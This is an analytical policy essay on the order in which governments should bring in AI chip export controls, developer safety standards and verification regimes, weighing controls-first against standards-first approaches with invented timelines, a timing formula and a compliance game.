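# Sequencing External Controls and Internal Standards in Staged AI Governance

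## Controls, standards and verification, and the gaps between them

In the rules for advanced AI, external controls restrict what a company or country can get, such as computer chips or access to a powerful model. Internal standards set out how developers must test and protect their own systems. Verification lets outsiders check that everyone follows the controls and standards. Staged AI governance brings these three parts into force at different times, and choosing the order is difficult because they are seldom ready together.

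Restrictions tend to be ready soonest. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, filed a new rule on AI chips on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Verification takes longer. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives expert estimates for checks built into chips that range from two years to impossible. Standards are hard to time. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an evidence dilemma in which a government that writes rules too early may entrench ones that do not work, while a government that waits leaves people exposed in the meantime.

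A government can restrict chips or model access today, but a safety standard and a way to verify compliance may be a year or more away. It has to decide whether to impose the restriction now, wait until the other two are ready, or link all three in stages.

### The three parts

Most of these rules act on either the hardware or the model. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the abilities of the most advanced systems of its day. Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them and enough compute can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes for others to download, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. An export control is a law that requires people to get government permission, usually a licence, before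 sending listed goods, software or technology abroad or sharing them with foreigners.

An external control is a restriction that an outside party imposes on a developer or a state, such as the November 2026 chip rule. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The threshold equals the output of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule is meant to stop companies that cannot buy the chips from renting them over the internet from a third country, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super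 Intelligence Technology* (2026).

A licence requirement still allows the exports that officials approve, so its severity depends on how they treat applications. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, though sellers still had to apply.

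An internal standard is a rule that a developer or a state applies to its own AI work. California's Senate Bill 53, a frontier AI law passed in 2025, is an example at both levels because California regulates companies within its jurisdiction, and the companies design their risk management practices and disclose the evidence behind them. The law also makes government bodies responsible for checking the companies' claims, so it contains both a standard and some of the verification for it.

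Verification lets others check that a control or standard is being kept. In the simplest example from Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to check that the chips stay there. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if the owners let the inspectors in. Most of the other methods they survey need years of research first.

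How long verification takes depends on what is being verified. Counting chips is fairly easy. Showing that nobody is using those chips for a forbidden training run is much harder, because a developer can spread the run over many sites. Confirming that a model is safe is harder still, since the science of testing models is young. Discussions of order can also miss that some verification depends on standards. Inspectors can check where chips are without any safety standard, but someone must set a safety threshold before they can check whether a model meets it.

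Forecasts of when verification will be ready deserve some caution because they are guesses about funding and politics as much as about engineering. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one kind of tamper-resistant add-on for existing chips in under two years. Two years later, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) still described mechanisms of varying maturity that needed more research and testing. The earlier estimate could still have been right, since it depended on an effort that may never have begun.

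### Two relations that are easy to confuse

"Controls first" means one thing when a government deals with its own developers and another when a group of states deals with outsiders.

When a government imposes a control on its own developers, it can also write the standard, and both apply to the same companies. If the control comes first, developers are subject to it for a time without knowing what would satisfy it. This is unfair to them and makes planning harder, but the government can end the problem by finishing the standard.

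Sequencing poses a different problem when a group of states controls outsiders while setting standards for its own members. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes one possible arrangement, in which providers would give large-scale compute only to certified developers from participating jurisdictions. If the control comes first, outsiders have reason to wonder whether the members will ever adopt their own standard. If the standard comes first, the members accept limits that their rivals do not face. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the resulting hesitation, saying that before regulating their own AI industries, major governments would want confidence that other major governments are acting as responsibly.

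The two relations also affect each other, since restricting outsiders can make it easier to impose standards at home. Scher and Thiergart point out that if strong chip export controls and very good security kept frontier development inside the United States, the federal government could regulate its own developers without fearing that the work would move elsewhere, at least in the short term.

Who does the checking also matters more in the second relation, because outsiders may not trust inspectors the members appoint. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes regional bodies, under institutions such as the African Union or ASEAN, that would certify compliance and handle disputes, so that verification does not rest only with richer countries. These bodies would take time to set up, which is another reason verification may lag behind a control that one government can impose alone.

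### Three kinds of gap

A gap is a period when one part of a staged regime is in force but another part it depends on is not. If no part is in force, the period is a delay, which may be just as dangerous but raises different questions.

A control without a standard is a restriction that applies before anyone has settled what would satisfy it. The US order of June 2026 that restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models was an example, because "protocols and standards" for future models were still to be worked out when the government lifted it, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Until a standard is settled, officials rely on their own judgement.

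Control without verification means that a restriction applies but others have no good way to tell whether people comply. The November 2026 chip rule comes close to this. It applies where a seller has "knowledge" that the chips will serve restricted customers. To show that it had no such knowledge, the seller is expected to keep records of the data centre's checks on its own customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, that is a red flag, which the seller must resolve before going ahead. This provides some verification, but only of paperwork, which starts with a business that would lose a customer if it reported a problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls policy without the technical means of verification and enforcement "a recipe for regime failure",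 and cites the history of arms control in support.

When there is a standard without a control, developers have a rule for their own conduct but nothing external enforces it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed an accord that commits the companies to internal controls, an internal team to test those controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary. It carries no penalties, names no agency to supervise it and does not specify in detail what the auditors should test, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*.

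The accord's timetable has a smaller sequencing problem. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed in December to hire the external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. An auditor who starts on time could spend a month without minimum standards to audit against.

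### How a rule starts, and how it ends

A date trigger brings a provision into effect on a fixed day, whether or not the rest of the system is in place. Companies can plan for a date, but it may come before the standard is ready. A legislature can also move the date, as the European Union did with its duties for high-risk AI systems.

A readiness trigger brings a provision into effect only when something else is complete. For example, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that governments could require secure, verifiable chips for certain uses once a design for them exists. This avoids a gap between the control and the standard it depends on, but someone must have the power to declare the standard ready. Anyone who doesn't want the control to take effect then has a reason to keep judging the standard unfinished.

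An interim control is one that a government imposes expecting to replace it with a fuller rule. US chip controls suggest that the label is a poor guide to how long a control will last. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its October 2022 controls as an interim final rule, a type of US regulation that can take effect before the agency has considered public comments on it. A year later it issued another interim final rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The 2022 controls stayed in effect until the new provisions replaced them (National Law Review, 2023), and the November 2026 rule is also an interim final rule.

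A sunset clause is more definite because it ends a rule on a stated day unless someone acts to renew it. A control that lasts until something supersedes it stays in force if no one acts. For a company waiting for a promised standard, that difference may matter more than the government's stated intentions.

All of these devices depend on credibility, meaning how far those affected expect a rule to apply when promised, be enforced, and be lifted on the terms stated. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips and certain model weights, failed on the first two counts. Exporters had to comply with most of its changes by 15 May 2025 and with the rest by 15 January 2026, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025). In May 2025 the agency announced that it would not enforce the rule.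 Formal repeal came only in November 2026 and also removed the export control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms. Companies that spent early 2025 preparing gained little from the expense, while those that ignored the dates probably lost nothing, so both might reasonably wait to see whether the next rule with a compliance date is enforced.

### An invented example

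Suppose a government wants three things. The first is a licence for large sales of AI chips, ready at month 0. The second is a safety standard for the developers who buy the chips, ready at month 12. The third is an inspection system, ready at month 18, whose inspectors can count chips and check that developers meet the standard. These dates are invented, and they stay the same whichever order the government chooses.

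| Order | Months 0 to 12 | Months 12 to 18 | From month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls first | **In force:** full licence. **Nobody can check:** where the chips go, or whether buyers are safe | **In force:** full licence and standard. **Nobody can check:** where the chips go, or whether buyers meet the standard | All three in force; inspectors can check both |
| Standards and verification first | **In force:** nothing. **Nobody can check:** where the chips go, or whether buyers are safe | **In force:** standard only. **Nobody can check:** where the chips go, or whether buyers meet the standard | All three in force; inspectors can check both |
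| Linked steps | **In force:** interim licence for the largest sales. **Nobody can check:** where the chips go, or whether buyers are safe | **In force:** standard, and a wider licence for buyers who adopt it. **Nobody can check:** where the chips go, or whether buyers meet the standard | All three in force, with licences tied to inspection; inspectors can check both |

Inspectors arrive at month 18 in every row, so the government can't bring checking forward by changing the order, but it can choose how much to restrict before then. The controls-first sequence produces 12 months of control without standard and 18 months of control without verification. Putting standards and verification first avoids both gaps but leaves a year with nothing in force, followed by six months of standard without control. The linked-steps sequence has the same control gaps as controls-first, for the same lengths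 of time, but in the first year they affect only the largest sales.

The year with nothing in force has a lasting effect because buyers already have the chips sold in that time when the licence begins. A later rule can cover some of those chips. For example, the November 2026 rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if a data centre starts using them to serve restricted customers.

Now suppose the inspection system arrives a year late, at month 30. Under controls first, control without verification lasts 30 months instead of 18. Under standards and verification first, a readiness trigger delays the licence until month 30, so standard without control lasts 18 months instead of six. With a date trigger at month 18, the licence starts on time, but the government has a year of control without verification, which it chose this order to avoid. Under linked steps, the middle stage lasts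 18 months instead of six, and buyers can hold licences based on promises that nobody has checked.

People dispute whether the order changes the dates, and the example leaves this out. A licence already in force might push developers to help finish the standard, or it might remove the government's reason to hurry.

There are three main positions on the order in which to introduce controls, standards and verification. The first is to use the restrictions that are ready and add standards and verification later. The second is to delay restrictions until developers can know what satisfies them and others can check compliance. The third is to tie each change in a control to a stated advance in the standard or in the means of checking compliance with it.

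## The case for putting controls in force first

On 19 November 2026, the new US rule on chips in foreign data centres took effect, and Representative Lori Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would set minimum federal safeguards for powerful AI models (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). The control was in force while the standard was still a draft. People who want controls first expect controls to keep arriving before standards, and they would rather use the restriction that exists than wait for the standard.

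Advocates of putting controls in force first make four claims. AI develops faster than governments can write standards for it. Nobody can take back exported chips or published model weights. A crude limit gives governments time to write a better one. A control already in force gives developers and rival states a reason to negotiate. Few advocates rely on all four claims, and those who would lift controls in exchange for concessions disagree with those who want to keep them.

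### AI develops faster than standards

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes the first claim at length in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). He writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for the very powerful AI he thinks may be only a year or two away. He worries that even the first steps governments are now taking are at least a year behind the technology.

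A few years ago, he adds, it was hard to know what a good law would contain, because nobody could say exactly what form the risks would take. Safety advocates therefore pushed for measures that would "preserve optionality" or give early warning, and he lists chip export controls and transparency laws as examples. A government can write a chip control without knowing what makes a model safe, because it needs to know which chips matter, which is an easier question.

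Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, make a similar argument for limits on computing power. Tests for dangerous capabilities can miss kinds of failure nobody has thought of, whereas a regulator can measure the computation in a training run and step in before the model is finished. They accept that computation is an indirect measure of risk. The measure also goes out of date, since developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation.

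Rapid progress is a good reason to expect standards to arrive late, but it makes crude controls less effective over time. It is also a reason to adopt any other measure that is ready early, including the transparency laws on Amodei's list, which don't restrict access to chips.

### Chips and weights that nobody can recall

The second claim is that withholding chips is easier to reverse than selling them. A government that decides it was too cautious can sell the chips later, but it can't easily take back chips that are already in someone else's data centre. Chung, in *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race*, says that one-time sales "transfer permanent capabilities to Chinese data centers beyond US control". "Permanent" is a little strong, since chips age and better ones replace them. But anyone who expects the next few years to be decisive will care most about that period, when the chips will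 still work.

Chung, a former US intelligence officer, opposes selling chips to Chinese customers but would let them use chips under supervision by renting computing power from US cloud companies, which would still own the chips and could cut off access in a crisis. Anthropic wants to go further and close off the data centres in Southeast Asia where, according to press reports it cites, Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on chips they could not legally import.

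Better hardware could weaken the irreversibility argument. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe "offline licensing", in which each chip has a fixed budget of computation and stops or slows down when the budget runs out. The owner must then apply for a new licence, which a regulator could refuse years after the sale. They cite an estimate that a version built into the chip's low-level software, or firmware, could be ready within a year. But a well-resourced owner might be able to tamper with it, so a sale to a state-backed buyer is still close to irreversible.

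Published weights are even harder to take back than chips, because copies cost almost nothing and never wear out. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy brief on competition between the US and China, points out that users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, which makes it available to any government or criminal group. But the brief mainly recommends tighter chip controls, which would only slow the training of such a model and would not stop a Chinese lab from publishing it once trained. The brief also observes that Chinese labs seem to be keeping their best models to themselves, which would make this part of the argument less pressing. Under current policy, irreversibility is therefore a much better argument for controls on chips than for controls on weights, since the United States has dropped its weight controls.

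### What a crude limit buys

Some defenders of chip controls say the policy was never meant to stop China altogether. *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls it a "strategic speed bump."

A wish for more time is also common inside the AI companies. In July 2026 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other labs signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which said that society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted on Reece's blog, 2026). AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reports that the letter had more than 1,000 signatories from frontier AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. People can sign such a request without agreeing that development should be slowed now.

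Al Ramiah and colleagues have the most detailed design for such a control. Their "Compute Pause Button" is a global system that would stop anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of computation. Regulatory proposals often set the first ceiling at 10^25 operations for a training run, and an expert panel would meet regularly to revise it. Governments would also allocate quotas for making advanced chips, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs. The quotas would limit the chip supply and give regulators time to introduce safety evaluations before the next jump in computing power.

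Even so, the proposal is not purely controls first. It compares rules, enforcement and verification to the legs of a tripod, and warns that enforcement without verification invites people to cheat in secret. But the parts would be ready at different times. Firmware licensing and limits on how many chips a developer can link together might each take under a year, while tamper-proof caps on computation need several years of research. A government that started with whatever was ready would be starting with the measures that a determined developer could most easily get around. Limits on linking chips are becoming less effective, because Google DeepMind researchers showed in 2025 that large training runs can work with about a hundredth of the bandwidth they used to need. A developer could also split one large run into smaller runs that each stay under the limit.

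It also matters which regulators get more time to prepare. A global cap slows every developer, so every regulator gets more time. A chip control aimed at China slows Chinese labs but not US labs, so it doesn't directly give the people writing US safety standards more time.

In its brief, Anthropic argues that controls could support internal standards indirectly. When two countries are nearly level in AI, companies feel pressure to release models without prudent safety checks, and governments avoid regulating for fear of falling behind. A lead would ease both pressures, and Anthropic thinks that closing the gaps in chip controls and stopping Chinese labs from copying US models could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. This is plausible, but only if the leader gives up some of its lead to move more cautiously. In the brief's favourable scenario for 2028, US labs keep releasing far more capable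 models and the lead keeps growing. Democracies get "breathing room" to set rules before China has similar systems, but US regulators still face a frontier that is moving as fast as ever.

### Reasons to negotiate

A developer that dislikes regulation can gain by dragging out talks about a standard when no control exists yet. Once a crude cap is in force, the same developer wants the standard finished because it offers a way out of the cap. A state that cannot buy chips has a similar reason to discuss terms for buying them.

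Several groups want to use chips this way, but for different bargains. As the Trump administration prepared to replace the AI Diffusion Rule, Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping a system of country tiers and using chips "as leverage to cut smart deals with geopolitical swing states". The administration later allowed conditional sales to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* interprets this as an attempt to keep some leverage through controlled access, and reports critics' fear that US companies will finance their own replacements. Anthropic expects the lead itself to give Washington more leverage when it seeks Beijing's cooperation on AI governance.

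Chung thinks that trading controls away is a mistake. The US restricts access to controlled goods for foreign organisations on its Entity List. It had extended these restrictions to the organisations' affiliates, but agreed to suspend the extension for one year in exchange for China suspending its controls on rare earth minerals. Chung argues that front companies can multiply during the suspension while China keeps building up its own export controls. He adds that companies that expect more such deals will keep their Chinese business, and that allies will see less reason to cooperate.

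The exchange shows that a control can extract a concession, but the concession was access to minerals, which brought nobody closer to an AI safety standard. A control can help produce a standard only if the other side believes that the government will lift the control in return for a standard, and not for something easier to supply. Washington has given China reason to think it might accept something easier.

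Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that smuggling has undermined the controls and AI has outgrown their focus on hardware, so on their own they will largely fail to slow China down. If that is right, lifting the controls is worth little to Beijing, and the arguments that they provide leverage and buy time both fail.

### Controls abroad, inspection at home

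Anthropic wants controls first for Chinese labs and nearly the reverse for US ones. In the US, it began by supporting laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Amodei reasoned that detailed rules written too early would probably miss the real risks and create pointless paperwork.

He now thinks the evidence is strong enough for binding rules. Under the plan in his essay, qualified third parties would test the most compute-intensive models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model based on the results, but only for those four risks, and with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Any restriction on a US developer would therefore follow a test, while Chinese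 developers are restricted without being tested and have no test they could pass.

The two positions are consistent. The US government can order its own companies to admit inspectors, which it can't do in China. The policies also differ in purpose, since the domestic rules are supposed to make models safer, while the chip controls are supposed to keep democracies ahead of a government that Anthropic considers dangerous. A Chinese lab with an excellent safety record would still be subject to the chip controls. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* likewise describes Amodei's alliance of democracies, fenced off by supply chains and export controls, as Cold War logic. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls, because they hold back labs it competes with. Its argument may still be right, but that interest is a reason to look for the same claims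 from people with less at stake.

Tighter export controls have plenty of supporters in Washington. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse the government of protecting loopholes for China to exploit. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* calls for a ban on selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them, while the US and its allies still dominate the supply. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes three measures that sponsors from both parties want in the annual defence bill. The Chip Security Act would target smuggling, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the Match Act would press allies to stop selling China chipmaking equipment.

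Many of these supporters want controls but are not asking for a safety standard to replace them later, so they support only the first stage of the controls-first position.

### The timing test

Whether an early control is worth having depends on how much harm it prevents during the gap and what it costs. An early control pays if

T(eh − c) + B > L

| Term | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
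| T | Length of the gap, in months | 6 |
| h | Harm per month without the control | 10 |
| e | Share of that harm the control averts without full standards or verification | 0.3 or 0.6 |
| c | Cost per month of living under a crude rule | 2 |
| B | Value of preventing irreversible transfers | 0 |
| L | Lasting costs, such as lost trust | 8 |

If the control averts 30% of the harm, it prevents 3 units a month and costs 2, for a net gain of 1. Over six months the gain is 6, which is less than the lasting cost of 8, so the control fails the test. If it averts 60%, the net gain is 4 a month and 24 in total, so it passes easily. The break-even point is one third, so a small disagreement about leakage can reverse the answer. A modest value for B can too. At 30%, the control would pass if preventing irreversible transfers were worth more than 2.

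B covers harm that continues after the gap from chips or weights transferred during it. Harm within the gap belongs in h, and counting the same chips in both would overstate the control's benefit. B also depends on leakage, since smuggled chips are as hard to recall as licensed ones.

A longer gap strengthens the case for an early control as long as the monthly gain stays positive, but it may not stay positive as people learn to get around the rules. Suppose the control averts 60% of the harm for three months and only 10% after that, at which point the monthly gain turns negative. The total gain is 9 over a six-month gap, which just passes, but only 3 over a year, which fails. Anyone who expects evasion to spread should therefore prefer to keep a crude control in force only briefly.

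The strongest disagreement is over e. Anthropic says that Chinese labs have stayed close to the frontier by smuggling chips, renting them abroad, and training their own models on answers collected from US models through fraudulent accounts ("distillation"). It concludes that closing these routes would make the controls much more effective. Chatham House concludes from similar leakage that the approach is failing. Anthropic also denies that better algorithms can make up for missing chips, because finding them takes many experiments, which also need chips.

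The size of China's lag in AI does not settle whether controls should come first. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the lag at several months or more and attributes China's shortage of computing power to a lack of capital as well as to export controls. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) credits the controls with a commanding US lead in key areas but says the effect may not last.

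Opponents of tight controls rely mostly on the argument that the controls will help China's chip industry in the long run. *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026) argues that the restrictions have sped up China's drive for self-sufficiency and strengthened rivals to US technology. Anthropic replies that China's big chip programmes began before the controls, and it cites an analysis in which Huawei produces only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Those figures are good evidence that China is far behind now, but weaker evidence about what China will be able to make in ten years, or whether it would have got there without the controls.

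People disagree about c partly because they want different things. The Carnegie Endowment warns that leaning too far towards control would shut US companies out of major markets and probably slow AI development. Supporters of the Compute Pause Button would count slower development as the benefit. Anyone who expects transformative AI by 2028, as Anthropic does, will choose a high value for h that rises during the gap.

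### Interim controls that stay

The main objection to putting controls first is that the crude rule never goes away. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticizes the US for expanding its chip controls year after year since October 2022 to close one loophole after another.

The timing test understates this problem because it treats the length of the gap as fixed. In the successful example above, the control averts 60% of the harm and comes out 16 ahead after the lasting cost. Suppose that the finished standard would prevent all the harm at no cost, but that officials work on it more slowly once they have a control to rely on. Each month of delay then subtracts 6 from the gain, 4 for harm that the control misses and 2 for the crude rule itself. A delay of less than three months erases the gain.

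A related worry is that officials with no standard to apply can do as they like. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's two models cited what CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls "undefined national security concerns". A company given such a reason can't tell what it would have to change.

The leading proposals contain few sunset clauses or published conditions for ending a control, which are the usual reply to this concern and would limit the damage. The expert panel in the Compute Pause Button would revise the ceiling, mostly downwards, since better algorithms let developers do more with less computation. Users' licences would expire unless renewed, but the limit itself would continue. Under the House version of the AI Overwatch Act, as Kasanmascheff describes it, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving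 some chip sales to China, so that lawmakers could stop them. This would check officials who loosen the control but not those who tighten it. Anthropic's brief sets no condition for lifting chip controls and describes the competition with China as a contest without a finish line, so a control meant to preserve a lead in it has no obvious end date.

Ending a control on a fixed date also weakens it as leverage, because a rival can wait for it to expire. Published exit terms give the rival a reason to act sooner, but someone has to confirm that the rival has met them. If the terms concern how a lab trains or tests its models, confirming compliance requires the verification that was missing when the control began. Until that verification exists, the government must either lift the control on trust or leave it in place.

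## The case for completing standards and verification first

A government would not face that choice if it had its standard and inspectors ready before it restricted anyone. It could tell a developer what to do to escape the restriction and check whether the developer had done it. The Toda Peace Institute comes close to asking for this order worldwide. It wants the UN General Assembly to start a process on verifying frontier AI "before the next major leap in capability", with the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks central to setting standards for testing and reporting. The last item on its list is a body with authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

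Few people hold that standards and verification must be complete before any external controls are imposed. Most of those whose arguments support this position also favor some early controls, or oppose controls for reasons that have little to do with sequencing.

### Enforcing a line that nobody has drawn

To restrict a model, officials need to decide which abilities are too dangerous to release and what safeguards would make them acceptable. Without those decisions, they may simply compare each new model with the last one they restricted.

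Fortune (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026, officials decided OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had capabilities similar to those that had led them to restrict two Anthropic models in June, and OpenAI had to delay the full release and split it into restricted tiers. The first case had become the standard for the second, and a developer planning a third model could only guess how similar its capabilities could be before officials restricted it too.

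A published threshold would let that developer test for the dangerous ability during training, add safeguards before launch and tell customers when to expect the product. It would also make favouritism easier to spot, because outsiders could compare an official's decision with the rule. If officials rely only on their own discretion, outsiders can't tell whether a company got quick approval because its model is safer or because it has better connections.

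In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) cite China as a country that reviews AI before launch without stopping its industry. Public-facing services there must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, and more than 700 large models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. The comparison is limited because the Chinese rules include content controls, and a government can decide what content it objects to without any advance in the science of testing models.

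Setting limits early also has a drawback. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, that inspectors might confirm that a model scored below the limit on a risk test and still not know whether the limit addressed the danger. Officials with discretion can at least respond to a danger that the standards don't list. The objection to discretion is therefore fairly weak against an emergency restriction that lasts a few weeks, but much stronger against one that lasts for years, because developers have to plan around it.

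### One-sided restraint

When nobody can check compliance, a developer that follows a rule is at a disadvantage to one that cheats. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes US labs that think a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no lab can risk slowing down alone. States are wary of limiting their own AI for the same reason. Baker and colleagues add that one-sided compliance may do little to reduce the risk, since a carelessly built system can cause damage far beyond the country that built it.

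Suppose two developers agree to limit the size of their training runs. The invented numbers below are the payoffs to one of them.

| | The other keeps the limit | The other breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the limit** | 3 | 0 |
| **Break the limit** | 4 | 1 |

Each developer gets 1 more by breaking the limit than by keeping it, whatever the other does. Both therefore break it and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both kept it.

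Now suppose that inspectors catch a breach with probability *p* and that a developer they catch loses *F*. Breaking the limit still gains 1 but costs *pF* on average, so keeping it is the better choice when

pF > 1

Inspection can be quite patchy and still work if the penalty is heavy enough. Inspectors need to catch more than half of breaches when the penalty is 2, but only a little over a quarter when it is 4.

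The same calculation is a problem for running standards and verification for years with no external control. If the penalty *F* is zero, catching cheats does not deter cheating. Bad publicity is a mild penalty, and when a state cheats, the other side may stop keeping the agreement too. But the heaviest penalties available to a government, such as cutting off a developer's chips, are themselves external controls. The argument from one-sided restraint therefore supports having verification ready when a control starts, but gives little reason to delay the control after that.

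Labs sometimes slow down unilaterally. Amodei said in November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* (2026). But that is a modest delay, and it provides little evidence about whether a lab would accept one long enough to lose its lead.

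Baker and colleagues also argue that controls imposed before verification is available are cruder than they need to be. The United States restricts chip exports to whole countries, which blocks harmless uses along with military ones. If it could check how buyers used the chips, it might get the same security from a narrower rule and let its companies sell more.

### Customers and states that look elsewhere

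A restriction that customers cannot predict gives them a reason to find another supplier. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the reaction to the June order on Anthropic's models. The next day, the Chinese lab Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and promised access without borders. A day after that, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese lab Sakana promoted its own model as free of export-control risk. Even Palantir, a US defence contractor, urged customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate".

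The order can't have caused these models to exist, because models take longer than a day to build, though it did give their makers a good selling point. Nor can it explain most of the growth in the use of Chinese open-weight models. These models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser published that figure less than three weeks after the order, so most of the rise must have come earlier. Price may be part of the explanation, since they say Chinese models are far cheaper. They also object to denying foreigners access to US models at all, so a ban with clear, published terms would probably not satisfy them.

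Chatham House puts more of the blame on inconsistency. The Trump administration scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, then relaxed controls on some advanced chips while placing a 25% tariff on them. Congress, meanwhile, pushed for tighter controls. Suppliers in countries such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan have to plan around these conflicting policies. Chatham House links the growth of "sovereign AI", in which states build or secure their own systems, to the worry that US policy may change again.

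Yet Chatham House recommends more kinds of control, including compute thresholds and limits on who may use frontier systems through the cloud. The harm it describes comes from rules that keep changing, and a government could also change a standard after finishing it. The premise is strongest as the modest claim that customers are more likely to stay if they know what would make them lose access and how they could regain it.

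### The tools for a slowdown

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which employees signed in July 2026, applied this order to AI development as a whole. It said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", Fortune reported.

They ask the US to help develop those tools, which would provide the means to slow down before any decision to do so. But a government could fund all the research they request and never use the results.

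Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, turned the idea into a three-step plan that September:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access. The evaluators check whether it follows its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
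3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Amodei calls the first step the key to verifying any promise to slow down and compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He does not insist that the steps happen strictly in order.

The plan starts verification before a common standard exists. Evaluators would do this by checking a company against its own claims about training, deployment and safeguards, as Amodei explains in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He expects companies to agree on shared standards more easily once evaluators are in place, which fits the argument from one-sided restraint. But a careless company could pass this check if it had promised little.

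Amodei does not apply the same order to China, where he wants to keep chip controls in force throughout. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, he expanded his domestic proposal from embedded evaluators to a law that would also include risk assessments, testing and speed limits on AI systems that build their successors. Common Dreams reports that the speed limit might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one.

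### What inspectors could check today

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that owners have described their declared computing work accurately, and that no undeclared work is going on in known or hidden data centres. Declarations need no new technology, but they are only a starting point, because a cheat can leave things out.

| Method | Readiness | Main limit | Source |
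|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Could start immediately | Owners must let them in | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to implement | Depends on how many people know of a breach and how loyal they are | Baker and colleagues |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | People may lie without being caught | Baker and colleagues |
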